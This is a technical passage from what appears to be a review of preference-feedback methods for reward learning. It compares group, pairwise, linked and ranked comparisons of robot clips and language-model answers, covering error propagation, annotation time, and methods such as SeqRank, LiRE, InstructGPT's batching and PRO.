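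With groups of four clips, a gap between the groups equal to the noise, and a spread within each group of half the gap, the verdict is right 92% of the time. A right verdict still gets 8% of its derived pairs wrong, and a wrong verdict gets 92% of them wrong. Together, these errors make about 14% of the derived pairs wrong. The same person comparing the same clips one pair at a time would get about 25% wrong, so judging groups is still clearly more accurate.

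That advantage depends on the person watching the clips in each group. If they judged these mixed groups by one clip from each, about 30% of the derived pairs would be wrong. That is more than with ordinary pairwise comparison, because errors would come from both the person's choice of group and the variation within the groups.

Mislabelled pairs from mixed groups mostly contain clips of similar quality. In this example, the clip wrongly marked as worse is better than the other clip by only about a third of d on average, so a reward model that learns from such a pair learns something only slightly false. This may help explain why mislabelled pairs did little harm in the CLRVis experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Their simulated ranker always put the clusters in the right order, so its only wrong pairs were of this kind.

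### Why a wrong group verdict does more damage

A wrong judgement of two well-separated groups reverses every pair formed between them, and the difference within those pairs is large. Suppose a reward model has 20 training pairs that compare hops with falls. If two of the pairs are wrong, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the model gives a hop a 90% chance of being preferred to a fall, which corresponds to a reward difference of ln 9, or about 2.2. The model still ranks hops above falls, but with less confidence than it should.

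If all 20 pairs come from one wrong verdict, no correct pair among them counteracts the error. The loss keeps decreasing as the model widens the gap in favour of falling, until training stops or another constraint limits the gap. Pairs about other behaviours may limit the damage, but the model treats similar clips alike, and the verdict has ranked a whole set of similar clips wrongly.

More verdicts reduce this risk, but slowly. Suppose there are 25 pairs and each verdict has a 10% chance of being wrong. If each pair gets its own verdict, the chance that most of the pairs are wrong is less than one in a million. If the pairs come from five group verdicts that each produce five pairs, most of them are wrong whenever at least three of the verdicts are wrong, and the chance of that is about 1 in 120.

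The timing of an error also matters, because the agent trains on the reward model between rounds. A reversed judgement in the first round can push the agent towards the wrong behaviour before the person makes any other judgement on the subject. The person will probably see the result in the next set of clips and can correct it, but a round will have been lost.

Little direct evidence shows how much correlated errors matter in practice. They may have contributed to the stuck policies under the all-pairs rule, but having too many repetitive pairs from correct verdicts may have contributed too. Researchers could test the effect of correlation by training reward models on the same clips with the same share of wrong pairs, scattering the errors at random in one case and concentrating them in a few verdicts in the other.

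### Did the group questions happen to be easier?

Error rates depend on the questions as well as on the person. Suppose half of all pairs have a gap of twice the noise and the other half have a gap of half the noise. A person will get 8% of the first kind wrong and 36% of the second, or 22% overall. If the same person skips the close pairs, the error rate drops to 8%, although their judgement is no better.

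The simulation by Kompatscher and colleagues skipped comparisons between overlapping groups but had no matching rule for close pairs. The researchers report a "slight decrease in errors" for groups, without a figure, and attribute it to the lower chance that several noisy impressions all mislead. But they had built both the averaging of impressions and the skipping into the program, so the lower error rate confirms that the program worked as designed and is little evidence of how accurately people judge groups.

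In the user study, people using the groupwise tool could avoid hard comparisons by choosing their own groups or removing doubtful clips, which the pairwise tool did not allow. They may also have made their task harder at times by looking for subtle contrasts in the chart.

Machine translation provides an example of how much easy comparisons can raise measured agreement between judges. At the yearly Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT) competition, judges ranked five translations of a sentence from best to worst, with ties allowed, and the organisers split each ranking into ten pairs. They hid a human translation among the machine ones to check for careless judges. *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011) measured how often two judges agreed on the same pair, using kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect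 agreement. Kappa was 0.439 without the pairs that contained the human translation and 0.487 with them.

In plain percentages, agreement rose from about 63% to 66%. An average contest had 19 systems, including the human translation, so only about one pair in ten can have contained that translation. These easy questions moved agreement by three percentage points, while the error rates in the user study differ by two. Agreement and error rate are different measures, but a modest difference in the choice of questions could plausibly explain the whole difference in error rates.

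Easy questions are also quicker to answer. In a study of faults in medical images, *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting* (2022), an expert compared all 1,225 pairs of 50 images, spending 1.23 seconds on each pair. With a sorting procedure, the expert needed only a little over 200 comparisons but spent 3.17 seconds on each. The images and the form of the question were the same, so the pairs in the sorting procedure were probably harder, because sorting skips comparisons whose outcome follows from earlier answers. Agreement between raters was slightly higher with sorting, so harder questions don't always produce a worse ranking.

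A fair test of accuracy would fix the questions in advance. Researchers could take groups with known true rewards and ask some people to compare the groups and others to compare individual clips from them, without letting anyone skip or edit. They could then vary the number of clips and compare the results with the averaging formula.

### Does reliability fall as more items appear?

The five-way rankings at WMT show how inconsistent people can be when they order several similar items. Across eight language pairs, different judges agreed on about 66% of the pairs derived from their rankings (average kappa 0.494), and judges who saw the same items again agreed with themselves on about 77% (0.654). Some of the changes when a judge repeated the task were between a preference and a tie.

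Once Bojar and colleagues had excluded the human translations, they found that judges agreed reasonably well only on sentences of up to ten words, and the median sentence had 20. They recommended showing fewer translations at once or splitting long sentences into parts. Their data support the idea that the amount to read matters, but every judge saw five translations, so they didn't test whether showing fewer would help, though it was a reasonable guess.

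*Simulating Human Judgment in Machine Translation Evaluation Campaigns* (Koehn, 2012) explains that WMT had judges rank five translations at a time because this yields ten pairs faster than asking about each pair separately. Koehn called it "an open question" whether ranking in sets adds distortions. His simulation couldn't answer it because it didn't include human judges' errors.

*Getting Expert Quality from the Crowd for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Bentivogli, Federico and colleagues, 2011) reports timings from a similar competition for spoken language, in which three paid experts and 52 online workers ranked sets of four or five machine translations of short travel phrases. The experts ranked 3,816 sets in 36.5 hours, or about 34 seconds per set, and the online workers took about 33 seconds per set.

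Each phrase had two sets of four translations and one of five, which together give 22 pairs. The experts therefore needed about 4.7 seconds per pair derived from their rankings, but nearly eight seconds per translation. The time per translation is a better guide to the work involved, because a judge has to read every translation however the answer is later used. *Crowdsourcing Relative Rankings of Multi-Word Expressions* (2022) uses a similar figure for planning, 30 seconds for a task with four expressions, or 7.5 seconds each.

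The following year, the organisers of the spoken-language competition switched to direct comparisons of two translations, pairing every system with every other, as FBK's *IWSLT 2011* (2011) describes. The systems and the test material also changed, so comparing the results with the earlier rankings isn't very useful.

*FiRE* (2026) reports higher agreement for direct pairs. Three annotators compared two translations at a time against a stated criterion, and kappa ranged from 0.57 to 0.81. *FiRE* attributes this agreement to the simplicity of pairwise judgements with explicit criteria, but it compares them with numerical scores, not with larger rankings. WMT gave its judges only minimal instructions, and its translations came from systems more than a decade older, so the difference from its kappa of 0.494 should not be attributed to showing two translations instead of five.

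*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) asked annotators to mark errors in translations shown either one at a time or two side by side. They marked the same error in both translations more consistently when they saw the two together, so seeing a second item can help people apply a standard evenly. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found better agreement when people compared items than when they scored them one at a time. Either task took people about ten seconds, much of it spent reading captions. Neither result shows what happens when the number of items grows from two to eight.

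### What happens with sets of four?

Best-worst scaling is a common compromise between a pairwise question and a full ranking. A person sees four items and picks the best and the worst. This gives the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except the two middle items. There are 12 possible answers, so one answer carries at most 3.6 bits of information.

The method can give stable results. *SemEval-2024 Task 1* (2024) used it to measure how closely pairs of sentences were related in meaning, across several African and Asian languages. To check reliability, the organisers compared the rankings obtained from two halves of the answers. The scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Since the format was the same throughout, the variation must come from other factors, such as the language, the texts and the annotators. A difference between two separate studies may therefore not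 be due to the number of items each one showed.

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) tested best-worst scaling on the emotional strength of words and phrases and found it more reliable than numerical ratings. The advantage was clearest when the researchers collected about five annotations per item or fewer. So people can usefully compare four items at once, but the study compared the method only with a rating scale, so it can't show that groups of four are better than pairs.

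Some researchers have rejected larger sets for this reason. *Top-Rank-Focused Adaptive Vote Collection for the Evaluation of Domain-Specific Semantic Models* (2020) asked its online volunteers only pairwise questions, arguing that best-worst scaling makes each vote more complex and gives researchers less control over which pairs are compared. It made this choice without testing best-worst scaling.

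The kind of difference people look for also matters. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), annotators either ranked summaries or rated them on a scale. For coherence, ranking gave more reliable results for the same working time. For repetition, ranking was less efficient than rating, and annotators said the summaries were hard to rank because most had little repetition. Comparing groups of clips probably has the same weakness. It should work well for comparing hops with falls, but poorly for comparing two groups of nearly identical hops.

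### How similar are translations and clips?

People ranking translations must order every item, while people comparing two groups make only one choice, which is simpler if each group is uniform. A fall is also easier to spot than a mistranslated word, which may take a second reading. One-second clips are perhaps closer to WMT's short sentences, on which judges agreed fairly well, than to its long ones.

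Larger sets also suit text better than robot clips. The judge reads the source sentence only once for each set of translations, so a larger set takes less reading per translation. Robot clips have no shared part that would save time in this way.

*Much Ado About Time* (2016) shows how much time workers can save by answering several questions from one viewing of a video. Workers answered between one and 52 questions at a time about what a video contained. Covering all 52 took 8.61 minutes of work per video when the questions were asked one at a time, because each needed a fresh viewing, and 1.10 minutes when they were asked together. Workers overlooked more when they had many questions, but they could have gone through all 52 together seven times in the time it took to answer them one by one.

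That experiment increased the number of questions about one video. Group comparisons instead give people more videos to watch for each question, so each answer should take longer unless people start to skim.

The effect of tiredness is harder to judge from this evidence, because participants in the 2025 user study had a short break after every three minutes of judging. Paid annotators who work for hours without such breaks may begin to judge each group by its first clip or two, and so lose most of the accuracy that averaging is supposed to provide.

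## Could better pairwise questions achieve the same gain?

A system can also get several training pairs from each pairwise answer by linking the questions. If a person prefers clip A to clip B, and B to clip C, the system can record A as better than C without asking. Two methods that do this, SeqRank and Listwise Reward Estimation, trained better policies on average than the same number of separate questions. By a rough calculation, SeqRank would have produced nearly as many preferences as the groupwise tool in the 2025 user study. But most of these results come from scripts that answer without mistakes, and neither study compared linked questions with group comparisons.

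### Defenders and challengers

Linking works only if preferences are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. People can break this rule if, say, they prefer A to B for its speed, B to C for its balance and C to A for its height. A reward model that gives each clip a single number can't represent such a cycle anyway. If true preferences are transitive, a derived pair can be wrong only if at least one of the answers used to derive it is wrong.

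*Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced SeqRank, in which a person compares a new clip, the challenger, with one they have already judged, the defender. The defender is the most recent clip in sequential comparison and the best clip so far in root comparison.

Suppose the system shows clips A, B, C, D and E in that order, and their true rewards are 3, 2, 1, 5 and 4. Each variant asks four questions:

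| Question | Sequential comparison | Pairs recorded | Root comparison | Pairs recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A or B? | A over B | A or B? | A over B |
| 2 | B or C? | B over C, A over C | A or C? | A over C |
| 3 | C or D? | D over C | A or D? | D over A, D over B, D over C |
| 4 | D or E? | D over E | D or E? | D over E |
| Total | | 5 | | 6 |

Four separate questions would give four pairs and require eight clips instead of five. Sequential comparison gives an extra pair whenever the clips keep getting worse or keep getting better. Root comparison gives extra pairs when a new clip beats the best so far, because the new clip must also be better than every clip the previous best had beaten.

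The gain depends on the order in which the clips appear. With the order B, A, C, D, E, sequential comparison would produce no extra pairs. For long sequences in random order, Hwang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.392 pairs per answer for sequential comparison and 2 for root comparison. The sequential figure is slightly too low, since the exact limit is 2(e − 2), or about 1.44. For four clips, their formula gives an average of 3.72 pairs in total, but counting all 24 possible orders gives 3.75.

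Short sequences yield less. With five clips, root comparison averages only 5.4 pairs from four answers, or 1.36 per answer.

In the 2025 user study, people gave about 204 pairwise answers over seven rounds, or 29 per round. Based on the averages above, if they had used root comparison at the same speed, starting again each round, they would have produced about 52 pairs per round, or 364 in total, compared with 381 from the groupwise tool. So linking pairwise questions could probably have achieved most of the reported gain in preferences without a chart, a clustering program or half an hour of training.

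However, it would not have matched the information in 381 separate judgements. Root questions become more predictable as the sequence goes on, because each new clip is less likely to beat the best one so far. The tenth clip has a one in ten chance of doing so, which means the answer provides at most 0.47 bits. By the thirtieth clip, this maximum falls to 0.21 bits.

### What SeqRank achieved

Hwang and colleagues tested SeqRank in an ordinary feedback loop, where the agent keeps producing new behaviour. In the simulations, a script used the true reward to answer every question correctly. They ran each method ten times on each task. The averages below weight all tasks equally.

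| Test | Answers per task | Separate pairs | Sequential | Root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five simulated walking, running and hopping tasks: return | 200 to 40,000 | 409 | 452 | 528 |
| Six simulated robot-arm tasks: success rate | 1,000 to 20,000 | 65.7% | 66.5% | 82.1% |
| Placing a block with a real robot arm: success rate | 800 | 34.4% | 41.0% | 50.5% |

Root comparison did better than separate pairs on all 11 simulated tasks. Much of the 29% increase in return on the movement tasks came from one four-legged robot, whose average return rose from 354 to 729. On the other four movement tasks together, the increase was 13%. Sequential comparison helped a little on the movement tasks and almost not at all on the robot arm tasks.

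Root comparison may do better partly because it keeps returning to the best behaviour, so the reward model learns more about what separates good clips from the best ones. A policy needs that distinction once it has learned the basics. The simulations don't separate this effect from that of having more pairs.

Some of the tasks used far more answers than one person could give. At three to five seconds each, 40,000 answers would take 33 to 56 hours.

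The researchers also asked 35 people to teach a simulated robot called Cheetah to run. Only five of them trained it from scratch, with 200 answers. For these five, return was 47.7% higher with root comparison and 38.6% higher with sequential comparison than with separate pairs. The other 30 gave 20 answers each to adjust models already trained on scripted answers. Root comparison did better there too, but much of those models' skill came from the scripted answers.

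Participants rated their satisfaction at 2.20 out of 5 for separate pairs, 3.00 for sequential comparison and 3.93 for root comparison. They said it was convenient to compare each new clip with their favourite. Root comparison lets people watch one new clip per question instead of two, which could make each answer faster as well as more productive. Hwang and colleagues also argue in their slides that separate pairs force a person to remember two clips for every answer, but that seems exaggerated, since people can forget each pair once they have judged it.

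For the real robot, the researchers trained a policy in a simulator and then adjusted it over 3,000 steps with the physical arm. The reward model was also more accurate with root comparison (84.9%) than with separate pairs (75.8%). The researchers do not say in the main paper whether a person or a script supplied the 800 answers.

### Inserting clips into a ranked list

SeqRank leaves many clips unordered. In the example above, root comparison never determines whether B is better than C or where E belongs relative to A. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by asking enough questions to place every new clip in a full ranking.

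The LiRE method uses binary search to place each new clip in a ranked list. A person compares the new clip with the middle one in the list, and the search then repeats in the half where the new clip belongs. If the person calls two clips equal, the new one joins the other's tier and the search stops.

For the five clips above, the method needs seven questions: one to place B, one for C, two for D and three for E. The finished ranking gives all ten possible pairs. Seven is the smallest number of yes-or-no questions that can always sort five clips, because there are 120 possible orders and six questions can distinguish only 64.

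At this size, LiRE gets 1.4 pairs per question, slightly fewer than root comparison did. Its advantage appears with longer lists. Placing a clip among 15 others takes at most four questions and produces 15 pairs, while placing one among 31 others takes at most five and produces 31. In general, ranking M clips takes on the order of M log M questions and yields M(M−1)/2 pairs.

Choi and colleagues started a new list after every 100 questions to include more varied clips. Each list held about 47 clips in nine tiers and supplied about 1,130 pairs, including ties. Using the 100 questions to compare separate pairs would have covered 200 clips but yielded only 100 pairs.

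These figures depend heavily on ties. The script that answered the questions called two clips equal if their true rewards differed by less than 12.5, which is 5% of the maximum possible reward for a clip. Without ties, 100 questions might be enough to rank only about 26 clips, which make 325 pairs. A person who tried to rank every pair strictly would therefore need more questions.

The lists helped even though they covered fewer clips. Choi and colleagues suggest this is because each clip is compared with many others. Pairs such as A over B, B over C and A over C together indicate that A beats C by more than it beats B. With separate pairs, most clips appear only once, and the reward model learns little about the size of the differences.

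### How much did the lists improve the policy?

Choi and colleagues tested LiRE on eight simulated robot-arm tasks, such as pressing a button or closing a box. The agents learned offline from a fixed set of recordings, without producing new behaviour for anyone to judge. The researchers collected these recordings themselves because on some popular data sets, an offline agent can succeed even with a meaningless reward.

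With 500 answers, agents trained on ranked lists succeeded 75% of the time on average, compared with 40% for separate pairs. But LiRE also changed the formula that turns rewards into probabilities. In place of the exponentials in the Bradley-Terry model, it used the rewards directly:

P(A over B) = R(A) / [R(A) + R(B)]

This linear formula magnifies differences between good clips. It also raised the success rate with separate pairs, though by less than with ranked lists, so not all of the gain comes from ranking. The averages below separate the effect of the formula from that of ranking, and also show the effect of training the reward model for more passes over its data.

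| Formula and training | Separate pairs | Ranked lists |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 300 passes | 40% | 46% |
| Linear, 300 passes | 54% | 75% |
| Exponential, 5,000 passes | 57% | 75% |

The lists added only five or six percentage points with the usual formula and short training, but about 20 with either the linear formula or longer training. They therefore helped, but comparing 75% with 40% overstates how much. Longer training alone improved separate pairs by 16 points, without any extra answers.

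The lists also needed fewer answers. With the linear formula, 200 answers arranged in lists gave an average success rate of 66%, higher than the 54% from 500 separate answers. At 1,000 answers, the lists reached 83%, close to the 86% of agents trained on the true reward.

Agents trained with SeqRank and the linear formula succeeded 62% of the time with 500 answers, so ranked lists did better. But Choi and colleagues may not have tested root comparison, which was clearly the stronger variant in the SeqRank paper's experiments. They give SeqRank's theoretical efficiency as 1.392, which is the figure for sequential comparison.

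A script answered the questions in all these tests. The only human data came from one of the researchers, who gave 200 answers with each method for a single button-pressing task. With the linear formula, the success rate was 43% for separate pairs, 74% for SeqRank and 91% for ranked lists. With the exponential formula, it was 38%, 41% and 78%. These results agree with the simulations, but they come from one person who knows the method and its purpose, so we can't tell from them how well it would work for others.

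Choosing clips by the reward models' disagreement improved the lists on two tasks but made them worse on a third, perhaps because it selected too many similar clips that were hard to tell apart.

### How far can one mistake spread?

Linking questions also means that one wrong answer can create several wrong pairs. In SeqRank's root comparison, suppose clip D has already beaten A, B and C, and the next clip shows a robot falling over. If the person picks the fall by accident, the system records four wrong pairs, ranking the fall above A, B, C and D.

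A less visible problem with a full ranking is that one wrong answer can put a new clip far from its correct place. Suppose the list contains 15 clips and the new clip is better than all of them. The search starts with the eighth clip, and the person wrongly says the new one is worse. The remaining three answers are correct, but they only move the new clip to the top of the lower half. It is now ranked below eight clips it should have beaten, and no later question in its own search can correct this.

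The mistake then affects other clips. The list now has 16 clips, and the next search begins at the misplaced one. A new clip that belongs in the upper half will lose to the misplaced clip, because the new one really is worse, and will end up in the lower half. The person has answered correctly, but the earlier error makes the system put the new clip in the wrong place. The same happens to the clip after that.

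This example uses an obvious mistake. People make more mistakes on close comparisons, and confusing two neighbours in the list usually moves a clip by only a place or two. But a search is more likely to contain a mistake than a single comparison is, because it involves several questions. If every answer had a 10% chance of being wrong, about 34% of four-question searches would contain an error.

Choi and colleagues tested this by reversing up to 30% of the script's answers at random, regardless of how far apart the clips were. LiRE lost less performance than separate pairs. On a lever-pulling task, it did better with 30% of answers reversed than separate pairs did with none. This is encouraging because random reversals include the obvious mistakes that do the most damage. The test does not cover repeated mistakes of the same kind.

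Ties can lead to wrong inferences even when nobody makes a mistake. Under the script's rule, a clip worth 10 ties with clips worth 0 and 20, but the clip worth 20 is better than the one worth 0. If both join the tier of the clip worth 10, LiRE records them as equal. People probably also judge clips equal when they can't see small differences, and these errors could build up in a tier with many clips.

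SeqRank's derived pairs also depend on one another. Hwang and colleagues proved that the reward model's error on new pairs still approaches its error on the training pairs as the number of rounds grows. Their guarantee improves at the same rate for root comparison as for separate pairs, and slightly more slowly for sequential comparison. The proof assumes that every answer agrees with the true reward, so it covers the dependence between pairs but not how human mistakes spread to derived pairs.

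### Is it better to ask for a ranking directly?

SeqRank and LiRE build rankings from pairwise answers. A system could instead show a person several clips and ask them to rank the clips in one question. Mathematicians have studied how many such questions are needed and whether showing more clips per question reduces that number. Most of this work assumes that answers follow the Plackett-Luce model.

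Zhu and colleagues derived a limit on the reward model's error after n rankings of K items. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features. Leaving out constants, the limit for fitting each ranking whole is

√(K⁴ × (d + ln(1/δ)) / n)

where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With either way of fitting, four times as many rankings halve the limit. If the system splits the rankings into pairs, the factor K⁴ disappears.

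Zhu and colleagues think the K⁴ in the formula probably comes from a loose proof. Taken literally, it would mean that ranking four items instead of two makes the limit four times worse, although four items provide more information. The formula gives only an upper limit on the error, so a high limit does not mean the actual error is large. Their simulation used sets of four and nine items and up to 500 rankings. As the data grew, fitting each ranking whole gave a smaller error than splitting it, and the gap was wider for sets of nine.

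LiRE's results seem to point the other way. With 500 answers, training on pairs gave an average success rate of 75%, against 67% for a loss based on the whole list. But that loss was simplified. It was based only on which clip should come first and assigned each tier an evenly spaced score, so it did not test the method that Zhu and colleagues analysed.

### Does picking only the winner help?

*PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018) studies the narrower goal of finding one item that is almost as good as the best of n, meaning that it would beat the best one with probability above ½ − ε. The system chooses k items for each question based on earlier answers, and it may fail with probability at most δ.

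If the person names only the winner, the number of questions needed in the hardest cases is on the order of

(n / ε²) × ln(1/δ)

The formula for the number of questions does not include the set size k, so asking for the best of ten items takes about as many questions as asking for the better of two. If the system shows random pairs from ten equally good clips, each clip appears in one question out of five and wins half of those, so it wins once every ten questions on average. If the system shows all ten clips every time, each clip appears in every question but wins only one in ten, which is the same rate.

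Choosing from a larger set of clips can give more information, but only if the person chooses reliably. When the clips are nearly equal and the person's judgement is noisy, the choice is mostly random. A larger set can still help if one clip is obviously better than the rest.

Ranking feedback is different. If the person ranks the best m items in the set, the required number of questions falls by a factor of up to m:

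(n / (m × ε²)) × ln(1/δ)

Saha and Gopalan also give algorithms that come close to this limit. In these results, the gain depends on how much of the order the person reports, and showing more items is not enough on its own.

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) reports a similar pattern in driving and moon-landing simulations. After 25 questions with three or five options each, learning from a full ranking gave significantly better results than learning from the preferred option alone. Ranking three options worked as well as picking the best of five.

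### A guarantee that improves with set size

Saha and Gopalan's result is about finding one good item, while a reward model has to score behaviours that weren't in its training data. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) point out that earlier guarantees for learning such a model, including the one by Zhu and colleagues, did not improve with longer rankings and could get worse. They prove a guarantee that improves as rankings get longer.

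Their algorithm, M-AUPO, chooses the set of options about which it is most uncertain on average and asks for a ranking. The guarantee concerns how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one. If every set contains k options, the shortfall after T questions is at most on the order of

d / √(k × T)

apart from logarithmic factors, where d is again the number of features. Increasing the set from two options to eight halves this limit. Equivalently, the system needs only a quarter as many questions to reach the same limit.

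Lee, Yi and Oh also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below the order of d / (K√T), where K is the largest set allowed. This lower limit is inversely proportional to K, while M-AUPO's guarantee shrinks only with the square root of K. A better algorithm or a tighter proof might therefore show a larger benefit from big sets.

### Fewer questions may not mean less time

These formulas give the number of questions, but ranking eight clips takes longer than choosing between two. If the time per question is proportional to the number of clips, a ranking of eight takes four times as long as a choice between two. M-AUPO's guarantee then requires a quarter as many questions, so the total time is the same. Ranking would save time if people could rank eight clips in less than four times the time they need to choose between two, or if some method came closer to the lower limit.

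Linked pairwise questions have a similar problem, because each question becomes harder. Binary search moves quickly towards clips of similar quality, which people find difficult to tell apart. The expert who compared medical images took 2.6 times as long per comparison when using a sorting procedure. LiRE did better with 200 answers than separate pairs did with 500, which is 2.5 times as many. If sorting slowed people down as much on robot clips as it did on those images, the two methods would take about the same time. Root comparison should slow people down less, since most new clips are clearly worse than the best clip so far, which the person already knows.

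LiRE also needs each answer before it can choose the next question. This hardly matters when one person is answering, but it slows down a team that could otherwise answer separate questions at once. Several people could build separate lists in parallel, but the lists would be shorter or they would need more questions overall.

The theorems on larger sets do not apply directly to group comparisons, because they concern people who pick or rank individual items. Mathematically, a group comparison is closer to a pairwise question whose two items are whole groups. Any benefit from larger groups would have to come from averaging out the person's mistakes or from the pairs derived afterwards, and these formulas include neither effect.

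## Do the findings carry over to language models?

Asking people about several answers at once can save time with language models too, mostly because they read the prompt only once. The advantage of comparing whole groups probably doesn't carry over, because a person can watch ten short clips in ten seconds but may need ten minutes to read ten answers. Developers have instead asked people to choose between two answers, pick the best of four or rank up to nine. No one seems to have directly tested comparing one group of text answers with another.

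### Why text is harder to group

Answers in Meta's human preference data average 284 tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). At an assumed reading speed of five tokens a second, or about 225 words a minute, one answer takes 57 seconds to read. The 2025 groupwise interface works best with fewer than 200 clips. Watching 200 clips takes about three minutes, but reading 200 answers of this length would take more than three hours.

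A person comparing a group of four answers with a group of six would read for over nine minutes and give at most one bit of information. Comparing the same ten answers as five pairs would take the same reading and could give up to five bits. With one-second clips, watching takes up only a small part of the time spent on each question, so a few extra clips add little time. With text, reading takes most of the time, so a group question saves time only if people skip some of the text.

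People do take such shortcuts. Ziegler and colleagues told their labellers to penalise inaccurate summaries, and some apparently just checked whether a summary copied sentences from the article. This check is quick, and copied sentences are usually accurate. The trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarising Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. Someone comparing ten answers at once would have even more reason to judge by surface features.

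Similar wording is also a poor guide to similar quality. Some of the other summarisers in that study paraphrased badly and often swapped names from the article. A summary with two names swapped has almost the same wording as a correct one, so a program that clusters summaries by wording would probably put them in the same group. A verdict in favour of that group would then train the reward model to rate the false summary as good.

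Finally, all the clips of a Hopper show attempts at the same task, so any two can be compared. A language model's answers to different prompts, such as a good poem and a good explanation of tax law, can't be usefully ranked against each other. The answers in a set therefore have to respond to the same prompt, and comparing them gives direct evidence about that prompt only.

### When does a ranking save time?

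A simple model divides the time for a question into three parts. Let p be the time to read the prompt, a the time to read one answer, and d(k) the time to decide on an order for k answers. Ranking k answers to one prompt takes

p + k × a + d(k)

Using the same number of answers for k/2 pairs, each with its own prompt, takes

(k/2) × p + k × a + (k/2) × d(2)

Both methods involve reading k answers, so the length of the answers cancels out. The ranking is faster if the prompt reading it saves outweighs the extra time for deciding:

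(k/2 − 1) × p > d(k) − (k/2) × d(2)

For example, if each comparison takes ten seconds once the person has read the texts, ranking four answers can take five comparisons, or 50 seconds, while judging them as two separate pairs takes 20 seconds. Ranking is then faster if the prompt takes more than 30 seconds to read, or is longer than about 150 tokens. For eight answers, which can take 16 comparisons to rank, the threshold is 40 seconds.

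The table applies these assumptions to texts from three projects. One is *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA's public data set of human judgements (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Its row is based on an assumed four characters per token. The prompt column includes any earlier conversation or article that the person has to read.

| Texts | Prompt | Each answer | Rank four | Two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
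| Llama 3, latest message only | 9 s | 57 s | 287 s | 266 s |
| Llama 3, with earlier conversation | 152 s | 57 s | 430 s | 552 s |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 132 s | 85 s | 522 s | 624 s |
| 2019 summaries, at maximum length | 100 s | 15 s | 210 s | 280 s |

With a short prompt, ranking four answers is slightly slower than comparing two pairs, but it gives up to 4.6 bits of information instead of two, so it could provide about twice as much per minute. This is an upper limit that assumes people make no mistakes. Ten seconds per comparison is also optimistic for long answers, since people may have to reread the first answer by the time they reach the fourth.

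The second row probably overstates the saving for Llama 3. Its annotators held the conversations themselves and compared answers at each turn, so they already knew the earlier text. The estimate is more realistic when an annotator has not seen the conversation or document before.

Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four to reduce this reading time. Picking the best of four gives no more information than comparing two separate pairs, but people read one article instead of two, which matters most when the article is much longer than the summaries. If picking the best takes three comparisons, judging the 2019 summaries in the table would take 190 seconds, against 280 for two pairs.

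### What larger sets cost in variety

Larger sets save time on reading prompts because they use fewer prompts. If annotators have time to read 12,000 answers, they can cover 6,000 prompts with pairs, 3,000 with sets of four or 1,500 with sets of eight. Having fewer prompts doesn't matter for a robot that only has to hop forward, but a language model has to handle every kind of request. A reward model trained on detailed rankings of poems will learn little about how to judge answers to tax questions.

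Meta chose pairs for Llama 2 mainly to maximise the variety of prompts, and collected over a million comparisons (*Llama 2*, 2023). The right balance between more prompts and more responses per prompt can't be worked out from labelling time alone, because it also depends on how well a reward model generalises from one prompt to another.

A larger set also helps only if its answers differ in ways people care about. Similar answers take just as long to read, but ranking them teaches the model much less. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that answers sampled separately from language models tended to express much the same values, even when they came from 21 different models. Asking one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" gave more variety. In tests with an AI judge, models fine-tuned on the separately sampled answers barely learned a chosen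 set of values and had win rates close to chance, while models fine-tuned on the deliberately varied answers had win rates of around 70–90%.

### InstructGPT and the repeated answers

OpenAI used larger sets for InstructGPT. Labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt to collect comparisons faster (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs, so about 33,000 training prompts would give roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs.

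The researchers first shuffled all the pairs into one data set, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass because the answers were repeated. In a ranking of nine, each answer appears in eight pairs. When the pairs are shuffled, the model trains on the same answer at eight separate points and adjusts its weights each time. One pass over the pairs is therefore like eight passes over the answers, and these reward models tended to overfit after just one.

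OpenAI solved this by keeping all the pairs from one ranking together as a single element of a training batch. The model scores each of the nine answers once, and the program uses those scores to calculate the losses for all 36 pairs and then averages them, so the whole ranking contributes to one update. This also saves computing, because the model doesn't have to process an answer again for every pair. The researchers report much better accuracy on new comparisons but give no figures.

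Averaging also limits the influence of large sets, so a ranking of nine has the same total weight as a ranking of four, although it yields six times as many pairs. Group comparisons of robot clips could use the same method. Kompatscher and colleagues dealt with their stuck policies by discarding most of the possible pairs, but a system could instead keep all 24 pairs from groups of four and six, process them together and give them the weight of one verdict.

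It is uncertain whether batching would help a robot. InstructGPT's reward model had six billion parameters and overfitted easily, while the small reward models in the LiRE experiments with ranked lists did better after 5,000 passes than after 300. Batching also doesn't correct labelling mistakes. If a labeller misreads the worst of nine answers and ranks it first, eight of the 36 pairs are still wrong.

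### Training on the whole ranking

A developer can also train a language model directly on rankings, without pairs or a reward model, as Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) did in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*. Their method, PRO, uses the model's average log-probability per token for an answer as that answer's reward. It puts these rewards into the Plackett-Luce formula, so training makes each answer more likely relative to those ranked below it. A second term in the loss trains the model to imitate the best answer, which keeps its writing fluent.

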